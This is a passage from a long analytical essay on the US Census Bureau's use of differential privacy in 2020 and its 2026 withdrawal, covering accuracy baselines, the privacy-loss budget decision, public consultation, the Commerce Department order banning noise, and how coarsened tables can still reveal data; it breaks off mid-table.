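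The reply is convincing for total populations. It is less so wherever the analysis depends on counts by race, because swapping had changed those. boyd and Sarathy are also right that the confidential file itself is not the truth. The Bureau estimates, for example, that the 2020 census undercounted Black residents by 3.3 percent and Hispanic residents by 5 percent. The best baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

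| Compare the new figures with | To find out | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| The figures published under the old method | What will change for people who use the data | Anyone |
| The confidential file | How much error the new method adds | Bureau staff, and outsiders where the old method left figures exact |
| The best estimate of the true population | How much worse the noise makes decisions that already rest on imperfect data | Researchers who can model the existing errors |

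Ryan Steed and colleagues compared privacy noise with existing data errors in a 2022 article in *Science*, "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy". They studied federal Title I grants, which go to school districts partly according to estimates of how many children live in poverty. They simulated the existing errors in those estimates and added noise from a differentially private method. The existing errors misdirected far more money than the noise did and particularly disadvantaged marginalised groups. Changes to the funding rules could reduce the harm from both.

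This suggests that some of the alarm about privacy noise should have been directed at errors that data users had long accepted, but it does not show that the noise in the census was harmless. Steed and colleagues simulated their own method, and the poverty estimates for school districts are different data from the block counts in the redistricting file. In those block counts, the noise was about as large as ordinary census errors. Existing errors are also a weak excuse for adding new ones, especially where a small difference can decide a court case or a funding allocation.

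### Agreeing on the tests first

The Bureau set the budget for the redistricting file in June 2021 but did not publish the full account of its experiment, including the comparison to guesswork, until December 2023. The National Academies panel could not examine that account in its review of the census because the Bureau said a journal was still considering it. Data users therefore had to accept less accurate figures based on evidence they could not properly check.

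An institution can avoid much of this by agreeing on a threat test before it chooses a parameter. The test should state what the attacker knows, whom the attacker is trying to identify, how to count a success and how often guessing would succeed. For the census, it might have read: "An attacker who knows everyone's name, address, sex and age should do little better at inferring the race of people who differ from their neighbours than someone guessing at random in proportion to each group's share of the block." The 2020 method comes close to passing this test, since the attacker is right 21.8 percent of the time and the random guess is right 20.2 percent of the time. The Bureau moved in this direction in October 2022, when its committee approved the settings for the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File and staff gave it an analysis of how well those settings resisted the attack.

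Measuring the cost requires a similar agreement about which baseline to use for each important purpose. If a baseline is confidential, the institution could have staff run outsiders' analyses on the confidential file, as long as it counts any privacy loss from publishing the results.

Finally, somebody outside the institution should be able to check both sets of results before the decision. Census records are confidential, but a Bureau policy let the editors and referees of the journals that reviewed the experiment use them to verify its calculations. If the Bureau had given independent reviewers this access in 2018, they could have asked for a comparison with guesswork three years before Ruggles and Van Riper pointed out that it was missing.

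## Who chose the tradeoff, and with what authority

Better tests of the threat to privacy and the loss of accuracy would have shown the Census Bureau how each setting affected both, but not which setting to choose. Adding noise protects people who differ from their neighbours and makes a small town's count less reliable, and no theorem determines how much accuracy a given gain in privacy is worth. A committee of Bureau executives made that choice for the 2020 census, after three years of consulting people who could comment but had no vote.

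### Privacy as a social choice

John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, had described this kind of decision as a social choice. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018), which he wrote with Ian Schmutte, treats accuracy and privacy protection as public goods, because once an agency sets ε, everybody gets the same tables and the same guarantee, whatever they would have preferred. Abowd and Schmutte credit the idea to Cynthia Dwork, who wrote in 2008 that choosing ε is "essentially a social question".

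In their model, the agency should keep raising ε until the extra accuracy only just makes up for the extra privacy loss, as the public values the two. They illustrate this with the federal Title I grants to school districts, supposing that the Bureau publishes one noisy count of eligible children for each district:

1. With L districts, the squared errors add up to 2L/ε² on average. Raising ε a little reduces that total at a rate of 4L/ε³.
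2. Each child loses k dollars' worth of welfare for every unit of ε. Abowd and Schmutte set k at $1,400, roughly what identity theft costs a victim.
3. Miscounting one child misdirects C dollars, the state's adjusted spending per pupil. The harm grows with the square of the misdirected money, and C² averages about 20 million.
4. At the best ε, the two sides balance: 4L/ε³ = η × Nk / (average of C²). N is the number of children, 46 million, and η is the weight on privacy relative to accuracy. With 13,000 districts, ε = 2.52 × η^(−1/3).

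If η is 1, ε should be 2.52, and a typical district's grant is wrong by about $2,500, or 70 cents per student. If η is 0.15, to reflect that misdirected money affects the whole population, ε rises to 4.74 and the error falls to 38 cents per student. At ε = 0.1, which is closer to what privacy advocates usually recommend, the error is about $18 per student.

The example shows what an agency would have to know, but it can't determine ε. The model measures privacy losses in dollars and misdirected money in squared dollars, so the result depends on the currency unit. The same calculation in cents gives an ε of about 11.7. Setting η at 1 is therefore not a neutral treatment of privacy and accuracy. Choosing η is a political judgment, and the model assumes a planner has already made it.

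Abowd and Schmutte also point out that the Bureau had been making such choices all along. When it published exact block populations for redistricting, it acted as if only accuracy mattered for that use. In *Vital statistics*, a University of Georgia article about the research, Schmutte said that policymakers had no rigorous economic framework for these decisions, and that a small, vocal group worried about privacy might therefore lead them to undervalue accurate statistics. According to the article, the Bureau was already implementing the researchers' framework for 2020.

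### The committee and the consultation

The demand for a new method came from inside the Bureau. The National Academies found no outside pressure to change how the Bureau protected confidentiality, whereas people had complained for years about the census's cost and undercounts. Abowd led the team that tested the 2010 tables for weaknesses, and then the work on the replacement. Engineers built the TopDown algorithm, and the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee decided which figures would be published without noise and set the privacy-loss budget.

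In the July 2018 notice that opened the consultation, the Bureau warned only that it might publish less detail. According to boyd and Sarathy, the Bureau's scientists expected users to welcome the chance to contribute. Many users instead discovered that the Bureau altered its data, and replied that they needed everything. Their answer was sensible, because nobody had told them that their replies could determine which figures received less noise.

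The Bureau then did much more than agencies usually do to explain its work and seek outside advice. Besides the demonstration data and the program code, it published blog posts, handbooks, webinars, interactive notebooks and a video for general audiences. Its two advisory committees set up working groups, and it commissioned a review from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. It also consulted tribal leaders.

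Taking part was still difficult. According to the National Academies, many users lacked the staff to meet the short, frequent comment deadlines, and others never heard about them. In July 2022 the National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, asked the Bureau to stop using jargon, complaining that earlier sessions had been too technical for lay participants and so did not count as meaningful consultation.

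The Bureau also made most of the decisions about dropping tables by itself. The Demographic and Housing Characteristics File has 36 block-level tables, compared with 73 in its 2010 counterpart. For a later file linking people to their households, the Bureau removed data for all areas smaller than a state without first discussing it with users.

Some of the requests and their outcomes appear in the National Academies' review and in a study by Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*:

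| Request | Who made it | What the Bureau did |
|---|---|---|
| Better counts for towns and other places outside the main hierarchy of areas | Users at the December 2019 workshop | Redrew the areas it used for adding noise |
| More accurate figures generally | Users commenting on each demonstration set | Raised the privacy-loss budget |
| Detail that a 2019 plan had cut from many tables | Data users | Restored much of it |
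| Exact populations for tribal areas within each state | National Congress of American Indians | Refused, but gave these figures a large budget |
| Exact counts of occupied homes, with at least one resident in each | State members of a federal partnership on population estimates, 2020 | Did not adopt it |
| Local measures of census quality without noise | The Bureau's scientific advisory committee, May 2021 | Added noise, at ε = 3 |

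The last request concerned figures such as the share of households in each tract for which a neighbour had answered, which help users judge how far to trust the local count. The Bureau added so much noise to these figures that percentages that should have totalled about 100 were often far from it. The National Academies found that the Bureau had never convincingly explained the risk of publishing the figures.

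The Bureau was mostly willing to change settings and restore detail, but it refused requests that would have required an exception to the guarantee. It had a reason to refuse, since exceptions weaken a guarantee. However, it had already made exceptions for state populations and housing units, and users who wanted another could make their case only to the committee that had drawn up the list of exceptions.

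### Why the budget kept rising

The first demonstration set, in October 2019, used an ε of 4 for tables about people and 2 for tables about housing. The final redistricting file used about 17 and 2.5. The combined ε for the redistricting file and the Demographic and Housing Characteristics File then rose from 40 in a March 2022 trial to 53 in the published version.

One explanation is that the Bureau responded to its users. The National Academies attribute the increases in the privacy-loss budget for the redistricting data to comments from users who had found large differences from the 2010 figures, and users acknowledged that each version was more accurate than the last. Under Abowd and Schmutte's model, the Bureau should also raise ε when it learns that noise does more damage than expected.

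A less flattering explanation is that the Bureau never had a principled basis for its choice of ε. In the school example, raising ε from 4 to 17 would be right only if the weight on privacy relative to accuracy had fallen about 77-fold. That figure doesn't apply to the census tables, which are different, but the Bureau would have faced the same question of what had changed. In its announcement, it credited user feedback and gave no weights that an outsider could check. Without stated weights, anyone can use the model to justify any ε after the fact.

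The early values may not have reflected careful judgments about privacy either. Abdu and colleagues quote Bureau staff who wrote in 2018 that reasonable accuracy had required values "far higher than those envisioned by the creators of differential privacy". The Bureau still began its public demonstrations the next year at a total of 6, which made every later increase look like a retreat on privacy.

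Both explanations are partly right. The Bureau did respond, but mainly to people who wanted more accuracy, because they could see what they stood to lose. A county demographer could compare the demonstration figures with the county's 2010 count. The only Asian resident on a block had no similar way to see how much each increase in the privacy-loss budget made their race easier to infer. The National Academies note that users never received an understandable measure of the added disclosure risk. This kind of consultation can lead an agency to raise the budget, but it cannot show when the increases should stop.

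The Bureau never set an overall limit on ε for all its 2020 census products, although the theory calls for an agency to fix a total first and then divide it among its products.

### What visible noise did to trust

boyd and Sarathy argue that a better-run consultation would not have resolved the dispute, because its source was a disagreement about what census figures are. Their argument runs as follows.

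The Bureau's statisticians had long accepted that filling in missing answers and swapping households made the census figures uncertain. Most users did not have to think about this uncertainty, because the published figures looked exact and the Bureau stood behind them. boyd and Sarathy call the common picture of the census as a simple headcount a "statistical imaginary", and they hold that the authority of the figures had come to depend on it.

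Differential privacy made it hard to maintain the picture of the census as an exact count, because the Bureau announced that it was adding errors and published its method. When users complained, officials correctly pointed out that the 2010 figures also contained errors. Some users felt cheated, since the Bureau was defending its new approach by discrediting data it had long asked them to trust. Further technical explanations only made matters worse for people who believed a census should not contain deliberate errors.

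The Bureau also removed negative and fractional figures so that the data would still look like a headcount. As a result, specialists in differential privacy could not fully evaluate the system without the noisy measurements, and the people most likely to defend it held back.

The argument rests on four years of fieldwork and 47 interviews, and boyd and Sarathy checked drafts with 54 people involved in the dispute. This is good evidence of how the participants saw one another, but weaker evidence that a shattered illusion caused the anger, because users also had more ordinary reasons to be angry. Files arrived years late, and some blocks showed occupied homes but no residents. Even a demographer who knows that every census has errors can object to a new one.

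A later comparison goes some way towards separating these causes. Sarathy and boyd (2026), in *Statistical Imaginaries, State Legitimacy*, examine four methods that the Bureau used or considered:

- Imputation, which fills in missing records by copying similar households.
- Swapping.
- Adjustment, a proposal to correct the counts for people whom the census was estimated to have missed.
- Differential privacy.

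Imputation and swapping, which were easy to describe and got little publicity, became routine without much argument. Adjustment and differential privacy both led to lawsuits. They were complicated, and they were highly visible before the Bureau had finished developing them. The dispute over adjustment eventually drew attention to imputation too, and the Supreme Court upheld imputation in Utah v. Evans in 2002.

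Four cases cannot establish a general rule, and Sarathy and boyd offer their comparison as a description, not a way to predict controversies. But it is a reason not to treat the absence of controversy as consent. The Bureau never published its swapping rate, so data users had accepted a tradeoff they could not judge.

People argued about adjustment for decades before the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, rejected it. Differential privacy, by contrast, went from announcement to publication in a few years on the authority of an internal committee. Sarathy and boyd suggest that a slower process might have built agreement but might equally have given the parties time to take sides, as they had over adjustment.

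*Centering Policy and Practice* (2024), a review of research gaps in the field, cites a 2022 paper by Sarathy whose title frames the politics of differential privacy as a move "from algorithmic to institutional logics". The contrast fits the census well. Someone reasoning algorithmically defines accuracy and privacy, then looks for the setting that gives the best combination, while someone reasoning institutionally asks who has the right to decide, what earlier commitments bind them, and where a person who loses can appeal. A tribal leader who asked why the tribe's count could not be exact was asking an institutional question, which even a clear explanation of how the noise works doesn't answer.

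boyd's book about the 2020 census, *Data Are Made, Not Found* (2026), concentrates on the officials who ran it. Hardy (2026), in *Counted*, the record of a Harvard panel on the census, introduces it as the story of civil servants working tirelessly and increasingly under duress. The subtitle credits them with having "saved" the census. This is a useful corrective to any account in which a secretive committee acted in bad faith. However, good faith does not give officials the authority to decide whose figures should get worse.

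### Where the decisions went

Abdu and colleagues studied the change from swapping to differential privacy with the handoff model, a framework for cases where one technology replaces another that seems to do the same job. The framework covers what the system does, its parts, where they connect, how they act on each other and what prompted the change. They found that the switch changed who made the decisions and what the decisions were about, even though both methods nominally did the same job of protecting confidentiality.

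Under the old system, Bureau statisticians made many specific judgments, such as which households to swap and which tables to withhold. Setting and dividing a privacy budget replaced much of this work. Computer scientists gained influence, while demographers and advocates found that knowing the census was no longer enough to follow the discussion. Experts had previously judged the protection after applying it, but now a proof established it in advance. Abdu and colleagues add that the proof gave the Bureau its first plausible defence against blame for future harms.

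The public debate then focused on ε. This helped in one way, because ε exposed a tradeoff that swapping had hidden. But it also drew attention away from other decisions, including what should count as a breach of confidentiality and which figures should be exact. Outsiders had no say in whether to interpret the law as requiring this kind of protection, because the Bureau regarded that as its own legal responsibility.

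A commenter who persuaded the Bureau to adopt a better value of ε could still be harmed by how the Bureau divided the privacy budget among its tables or by its choice of post-processing method.

Abdu and colleagues also explain why the Bureau's extensive transparency produced little trust. People wanted transparency for conflicting purposes. The Bureau at first withheld the noisy measurements, partly to protect confidence in the official counts, and lost the confidence of researchers as a result. State demographers wanted to know which decisions were still open, which they could not learn from the program code.

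Disclosure sometimes led to changes. The December 2019 workshop exposed serious distortions from post-processing, and the Bureau revised the algorithm. This worked because users could show a specific fault and the engineers were able and willing to fix it. When users disagreed with the Bureau's priorities, they had information but no power to change those priorities.

Abdu and colleagues recommend that agencies support trusted experts within each community who can interpret documents and datasets, rather than relying on those materials alone. This would probably have helped the tribal consultations, but it would not have been enough on its own, because some of the groups already had experts. The state demographers who asked for exact counts of occupied homes had correctly traced the impossible results to the separate processing of people and housing, but the Bureau still did not adopt their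 remedy. The study used public documents and no interviews, so it cannot show how the committee weighed such requests.

### The Bureau's defence

The Bureau first argues that it had no choice about protecting confidentiality. In a 2020 presentation, Michael Hawes, a Bureau official who often explained the new system to the public, called this protection "both a legal obligation and a core component of our institutional culture." *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, which Hawes wrote with Abowd, calls conventional methods "too fragile" to meet the new threat. If that is right, the Bureau would have broken the law by keeping them.

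This is a strong argument for doing something, but it does not determine a particular budget. Title 13 does not define "identify" or mention ε. The final setting would have been illegal if the law had required the October 2019 level of protection. If the law permitted the final setting, it also permitted a wide range of others, and somebody had to choose among them.

The Bureau was also legally required to deliver the state populations by December 31, 2020, and the redistricting figures three months later. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (2018), by Bureau staff, describes a system still under development when the first deadline was already fixed. The pandemic then delayed the count, and the Bureau had trouble getting an extension, so it put the redistricting file first and slowed work on the others. Under those conditions, nobody could have reopened the whole design after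 each round of comments.

However, the Bureau had created much of this pressure by deciding so late. The format of the redistricting file was already fixed when the consultation on noise began in earnest. The National Academies point out that publishing less detail about race in that file might have greatly improved privacy without making the file less useful. By the time of the consultation, it was too late to bring the states, parties and map-drawers into such a change, so they were offered a choice of settings but not some of the better alternatives.

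The Bureau's best argument is that its 2020 process was more open than the one it replaced. Swapping depended on secrecy, so the Bureau could not have opened its settings to public debate. In 2020, for the first time, outsiders could see the privacy-loss budget, test its effects and object. The Bureau received far more criticism for this tradeoff than for those it had kept secret over the previous three decades. It would be bad if other agencies concluded that they should keep their tradeoffs secret. But a decision that affects political representation should meet a higher standard than being more open than a secret process.

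Hawes (2020), in *Implementing Differential Privacy*, drew seven lessons for other organisations while the count was still under way. Hawes acknowledged that the change had raised questions about how to balance privacy and accuracy, which uses of the data should take priority, and what statistical offices would publish in future. These are questions about values, and the Bureau knew they were open more than a year before the committee chose the final budget.

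The National Academies' 2023 review is the closest thing to an independent verdict. The panel declined to judge differential privacy in general, supported the aim of stronger protection, and found nothing wrong in principle with the original decision to develop the method. It mainly criticized the decision to continue once it became clear that the system would struggle to produce timely and accurate data. In the panel's view, continuing arguably put confidentiality ahead of a statistical agency's first duty, which is to produce useful statistics.

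The panel also found that the Bureau had abandoned its usual planning practices. It had tested mail-out census forms on a small scale for several decades before using them for most homes in 1970. It gave differential privacy no comparable trial and did not first get users to agree to it. For 2030, the panel recommended exact total populations for every unit of government, however small, and a complete plan by 2027 or 2028.

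Britain's Office for National Statistics reached a different decision. It tried differential privacy on death records, found serious bias when it used a top-down method, and chose a mixture of other protections for its 2021 census. Its problem was easier, though. England has 309 local authorities, while the United States has more than 40,000 local governments, many of them tiny, and US courts expect block-level figures for redistricting.

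In March 2021 Alabama sued the Commerce Department and the Bureau, alleging that differential privacy would give states "intentionally skewed" redistricting data (Abdu et al.). A federal court ruled for the government on procedural grounds without settling the technical dispute. The case was over by September (boyd and Sarathy).

### Options, losers and a decider

A legitimate choice would have needed a short list of real alternatives, described by their effects on people. For the redistricting file, it might have looked like this:

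| Option | Who would gain | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the larger April 2021 budget | Respondents: an observer's success rate stays at 43 percent | Small towns and small racial groups, whose counts stay less accurate |
| Adopt the June 2021 budget | Places and groups that need accurate counts | Respondents: the success rate rises to 74 percent |
| Publish exact totals for every local government | Towns and tribes, whose populations would be beyond dispute | People in very small places, whose location would be easier to confirm |
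| Publish less detail about race for blocks | Respondents who differ from their neighbours | Map-drawers and researchers who need that detail |

The success rates assume an observer who knows every other record and has a 5 percent false alarm rate. The table leaves out combinations, and the Bureau would have had to add numbers for the effects on towns and tribes. Even so, a mayor or a civil rights group could have argued about it without knowing what ε means. It also lists respondents among those who lose, which the demonstration data did not.

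Deciding who should make the choice is harder. Congress or the Secretary of Commerce would be answerable to voters, but statistical agencies have some independence because politicians may prefer figures that help their own side. The Commerce Department did overrule the Bureau in 2026, but states had received the redistricting file five years earlier, so it was too late to help anyone harmed by the original choice.

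Deciding early could avoid some of this risk. If officials choose among the options using the previous census, before anybody has seen the new counts, they cannot easily tell which setting will favour their party in a particular district. Bureau experts could still draw up the options and recommend one. The committee would have to publish its reasons, including a written answer to each group whose request it refused. An official outside the Bureau could send the decision back once, before a fixed date. The National Congress of American Indians could then have disputed the committee's stated reasons to an official who could still change the result.

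## How the guarantee was withdrawn in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick, an official outside the Census Bureau, issued an order overruling the Bureau on how to protect published data. The order took effect the same day, with no opportunity for public comment. It ended the use of differential privacy in new Bureau products, although its text never mentions differential privacy.

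### The text of the order

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as Department Administrative Order 216-26, sorts methods of protecting published data into three categories:

- Coarsening reduces detail, for example by rounding figures, grouping them or giving ranges.
- Suppression openly withholds particular values.
- Noise infusion modifies a dataset by adding random values to some of its entries.

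Coarsening is the preferred method for every product. Agencies may use suppression only as a last resort, when a law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat the product's accuracy or usefulness. Agencies may not use noise infusion. The order sets no minimum accuracy or maximum risk for a product.

The rules cover everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish, but not data that the statistical agencies share among themselves, or paid work for other bodies that uses no confidential data. Before an agency releases a product, its director and the department's lawyers must evaluate the laws that apply to the product. In its explainer *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the nonpartisan Data Foundation expects this legal review to determine much of the order's practical effect.

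Lutnick issued the order under general laws on running federal departments and on the Commerce Department's powers. The order cites Title 13, the census confidentiality law, only as a constraint, and a separate clause bars any interpretation of the policy that conflicts with the law. The ban on noise would therefore not apply if Title 13 required noise. But an agency can nearly always satisfy a confidentiality law by publishing less, so the clause is unlikely to protect any particular method from the ban. It would matter mainly if another law required the Bureau to publish figures too detailed to be safe without noise.

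### Where the Bureau drew the line

The order left the details to the agencies. In July, the Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, a 12-person internal committee that clears releases, issued its first rules. In August, the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* confirmed that the ban includes swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones).

Swapping does not obviously fit the order's definition, because it moves real records around and adds no random values to them. Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, explained the decision at a conference in August. He said that the academic literature and the Bureau itself had long classed swapping as noise infusion, according to the Data Foundation's *Accuracy Access and Confidentiality*. The Bureau therefore lost both the method it adopted for 2020 and the one it used for the three censuses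 before that.

Some random methods remain legal, including probabilistic rounding, in which chance decides whether a figure is rounded up or down. Suppose an agency publishes multiples of five and the true count is 7. It publishes 5 with probability 3/5 and 10 with probability 2/5, so the results average 7. In effect, this adds random noise of minus two or plus three.

Probabilistic rounding does not provide differential privacy. A true count of 5 is always published as 5, while a true count of 6 is published as 10 one time in five. If an observer knows that the count is 5 without Dana and 6 with her, a published figure of 10 proves that she was counted. The method satisfies the definition only if δ is at least 1/5, about two billion times the δ that the Bureau used in 2020. The new rules therefore allow certain random changes to published figures but exclude the methods that come with a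 proof.

Even probabilistic rounding is unavailable for 2030 census products. For other products, it needs approval from the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, which chose the 2020 privacy-loss budget.

### Effects so far

The ban applies only to new products. The published 2020 census tables stand, and the Bureau may go on using internal files that already contain noise as long as it adds no more. The table combines the Bureau's guidance with a report on the August conference by Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*

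| Product | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | The Bureau must redesign its protections. It plans to release demonstration data in mid-2027 |
| American Community Survey | New methods arrive gradually, with a full transition by 2029 |
| County Business Patterns, which counts firms and employees by industry and place | The Bureau is looking for alternatives to noise |
| Job statistics based on state unemployment insurance records | Noise continues where agreements with 12 states require it, until the parties revise them |
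| Main economic indicators | Little change, because most already rely on suppression |

The American Community Survey was the first major product affected. The Bureau usually publishes the survey's one-year estimates in early September, but on August 4 it postponed the 2025 estimates indefinitely. In a notice that The Census Project (2026) quoted in a letter of protest to Lutnick, the Bureau said it was assessing the order's impact and seeking solutions that complied with it. The Census Bureau's *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026) came out on October 29, about seven weeks later than usual.

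The delay did not obviously lead to a loss of detail. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of the new tables with those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence of a systematic reduction. This is somewhat reassuring, but the one-year estimates are an easy test because they cover only areas with at least 65,000 residents (20,000 for a few supplementary tables), where fewer people stand out from their neighbours.

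The five-year estimates, which cover places of every size, will be a harder test. They normally appear in December, but on December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was working toward a January 2027 release. Only one of the five years of data in that release will have the new protections, and the first five-year release entirely without noise will be the one for 2029. The full effect on small places may not appear until then. *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026) reports that 59 percent of North Carolina's incorporated municipalities have no more than 2,500 residents.

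Redistricting data is likely to lose the most detail. Bureau officials told the August conference that the 1980 redistricting file was the last one without noise. It had less detail on race than later files, no count of the voting-age population, and block data for only some areas. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* reports that Abowd told NPR most mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable.

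The 2027 demonstration data should at least give outsiders a better baseline than the 2010 figures they had to use last time, which swapping had already altered. The Bureau plans to supply a simulated version of the confidential file, so that anyone can measure how the new protections change unprotected data.

### The argument for the ban

The order gives no reason beyond the department's aim of providing accurate and objective information. A department spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, later told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its figures, but did not respond to a request for examples. At the August conference, Bureau officials said that noise also changes figures in ways that are hard to explain. They called the balance between detail, accuracy and confidentiality a policy question and said the department had now put accuracy first.

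This argument has some merit. Post-processing left errors in the 2020 tables that even specialists struggle to describe. A coarsened figure is less detailed but still true, and any reader can see how imprecise it is when a table gives a town's Native American population as "10 to 19".

The department can also argue that someone answerable to voters should make this choice, which a committee of civil servants made in 2021. The Data Foundation takes no position on whether the order should stand, but it considers the priority given to accuracy a legitimate decision for accountable officials.

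But the order bans adding noise without setting any standard of accuracy. In the trial run on 2010 data, the 2020 method changed county populations by 1.75 people on average. Rounding the same populations to the nearest ten, which the order allows, would change them by 2.5 on average, though never by more than five.

Lutnick's order would forbid even a tiny amount of noise. By the formula for discrete Gaussian noise, a table with a privacy-loss budget of ρ = 25 would have about one wrong count in 134,000. It would protect almost nobody but would be far more accurate than a table rounded to the nearest hundred. If Lutnick had wanted only to put accuracy first, he could have ordered a larger budget or exact totals for every town, and left the method to the Bureau's staff. At least three speakers at the August conference made similar objections, accepting that the department may choose accuracy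 but not that it should choose the technique.

### What coarsened totals can reveal

Critics also doubt that coarsening protects people. Rounding to the nearest ten sometimes hides Dana's answer completely, but it can also reveal it. If 11 other residents of her block are Hispanic, the published figure is 10 whatever she answers. If 14 are, the figure is 20 if she answers that she is Hispanic and 10 if she doesn't, so an observer who knows everyone else's answer learns hers with certainty. Coarsening therefore sets no limit on how much a published figure can change an observer's odds about a person's answer.

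Grouping has a similar weakness. In their guest post on Scott Aaronson's blog, Dwork, Abowd and five co-authors illustrate it with a fictional county that has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Title 13 protects businesses as well as people, so the Bureau may not reveal how many employees any of the four firms has. It publishes only totals that combine two firms. The numbers below are invented.

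| Published total | Firms it combines | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| A: beer-related firms in North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 42 |
| B: beer-related firms in South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 43 |
| C: brewing in the county | Both breweries | 48 |
| D: bottling in the county | Both bottlers | 37 |
| E: publicly owned firms in the county | North Bend brewery and South Bend bottler | 55 |

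Anyone can now work out all four figures:

1. Add C and E. The sum, 103, counts the North Bend brewery twice and each of the South Bend firms once.
2. Subtract B, which is the total for the two South Bend firms. This leaves 60, or twice the North Bend brewery.
3. The North Bend brewery therefore has (C + E − B)/2 = 30 employees.
4. Subtract 30 from A, C and E in turn. The North Bend bottler has 12 employees, the South Bend brewery 18 and the South Bend bottler 25.

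No single total reveals a firm's size. Without E, the other four totals are consistent with 36 sizes for the North Bend brewery, from 6 to 41 employees. Adding E, from the ownership table, leaves only one possible size, although that table looks as harmless as the others.

Dwork and her co-authors conclude that coarsening "can't be fixed", a stronger claim than the example supports. The order also allows rounding. If the Bureau rounded all five totals to the nearest ten, an attacker could work out only that the brewery has between 28 and 36 employees. Withholding the ownership table would also protect the brewery in this small example. But a real agency publishes millions of overlapping totals, and staff would have to find every combination that reveals somebody's data. Withholding one value often means withholding others, so that nobody can recover it by subtraction. A differentially private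 method avoids this search, because the composition rule limits the total privacy loss whichever tables an attacker combines.

### Whether a better deployment would have saved it

One explanation for the ban is that the Bureau was itself to blame, because the troubles of 2020 left the guarantee with too few supporters when the department acted against it.

The department's stated reasons fit this explanation, since they repeat complaints that data users had been making since 2019, but the reaction to the order does not fit it well. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), a critique by the Association of Public Data Users, notes that even critics of the 2020 methods have "deep concerns" about the ban. The National Congress of American Indians, which had pressed the Bureau for exact tribal populations, signed The Census Project's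 letter in September. That letter asked only for an end to the survey delay, so signing it does not prove support for noise. Still, many of the people whom the 2020 system had annoyed opposed the order.

The other explanation is that political aims would have ended the guarantee however well the Bureau had handled it. The evidence for this is circumstantial, but there is a fair amount of it:

- Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, founded the Center for Renewing America. Dwork and her co-authors quote the group's complaint that, under differential privacy, "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals", even if the census asks about citizenship.
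- Bureau officials told the August conference that Vought's office had repeatedly raised concerns about noise infusion.
- America First Legal, which the White House adviser Stephen Miller co-founded, sued in 2025 to force the release of new 2020 census results. A three-judge court ruled that the group had sued too late. It refiled the case, which still challenges another of the Bureau's statistical techniques.
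- According to Jarosz and colleagues, leaked plans for the 2030 census use the order as a reason to drop questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation.

Bureau officials denied that the order had political objectives, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). Dwork and Abowd, who co-wrote the guest post, also have a stake in the dispute, since Dwork co-invented differential privacy and Abowd brought it to the census. The Bureau adopted it during Donald Trump's first term, so his administrations have not always opposed it. The ban does not by itself reveal who is a citizen. To find non-citizens in published tables, officials would need tables detailed enough to identify them, and Title 13 still prohibits publishing such tables.

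The breadth of the ban is the best evidence that the department was not repairing the faults of 2020. The ban covers the noise that has protected the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a set of local job statistics, since 2002, and those statistics had nothing to do with the redistricting dispute. An official who wanted to fix the 2020 system would have started with post-processing or the accuracy of small-area counts.

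Political aims therefore probably explain the decision better than the flawed deployment does, though the deployment made it easier to justify. Had the 2020 census gone more smoothly, the department would have lacked its best public argument. In the comments under the guest post, Aaronson conceded that specialists could have explained differential privacy better, but doubted that any explanation would have persuaded officials who did not care about privacy. More support would not necessarily have helped either, because none of the guarantee's defenders had the power to stop the order. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to federal agencies to question its rationale and the lack of consultation, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?* (2026), but her letter could not suspend it.

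### What the order could not take back

The order ended a promise about future publications, so respondents in 2030 will not have a proven limit on what the tables reveal about them. The Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* now carries a notice that its contents are no longer current.

Respondents in 2020 are in a different position, because the noise is already in the published tables and nobody outside the Bureau can remove it, whoever is in office. The redistricting file's limit of ρ = 2.63, with its published exceptions, still holds as it did in August 2021. This protection is unusually strong because the random errors are permanent in millions of downloaded files, whereas an agency can go back on a promise not to look at its records.

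The Bureau can still make that noise irrelevant by publishing exact counts from the same records. Suppose it published 14 as the number of Hispanic residents on Dana's block, when the true count was 12. If a later government published the exact count, the old noise would no longer protect her. The records stay confidential until 2092, and the order bars noise from any new product made from them. Such products would add privacy losses that no finite ρ can bound. A successful lawsuit for new 2020 results could have had the same effect on a much larger scale.

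The noise also never protected respondents from officials who can read the confidential file. Only the law protects them from those officials. In a comment on the guest post, Jacob Oertel wrote that Congress suspended census confidentiality in 1942, and that census data then helped the government locate Japanese Americans for internment.

### What keeps a guarantee in force

The law did not change between the adoption of differential privacy and its removal. Acting director George Cook told the August conference that the Bureau's reading of Title 13 had not changed either, and that the statute still forbids publishing data that would let somebody re-identify people by reconstructing records. Because Title 13 does not specify a test for whether data would allow this, the Bureau could abandon swapping in 2017 to meet this duty and describe the same duty in 2026 as compatible with a ban on all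 noise.

How easily somebody can withdraw a guarantee depends on what it rests on:

| Basis | Census example | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | The Bureau's decision to use differential privacy | The Secretary of Commerce, in a day |
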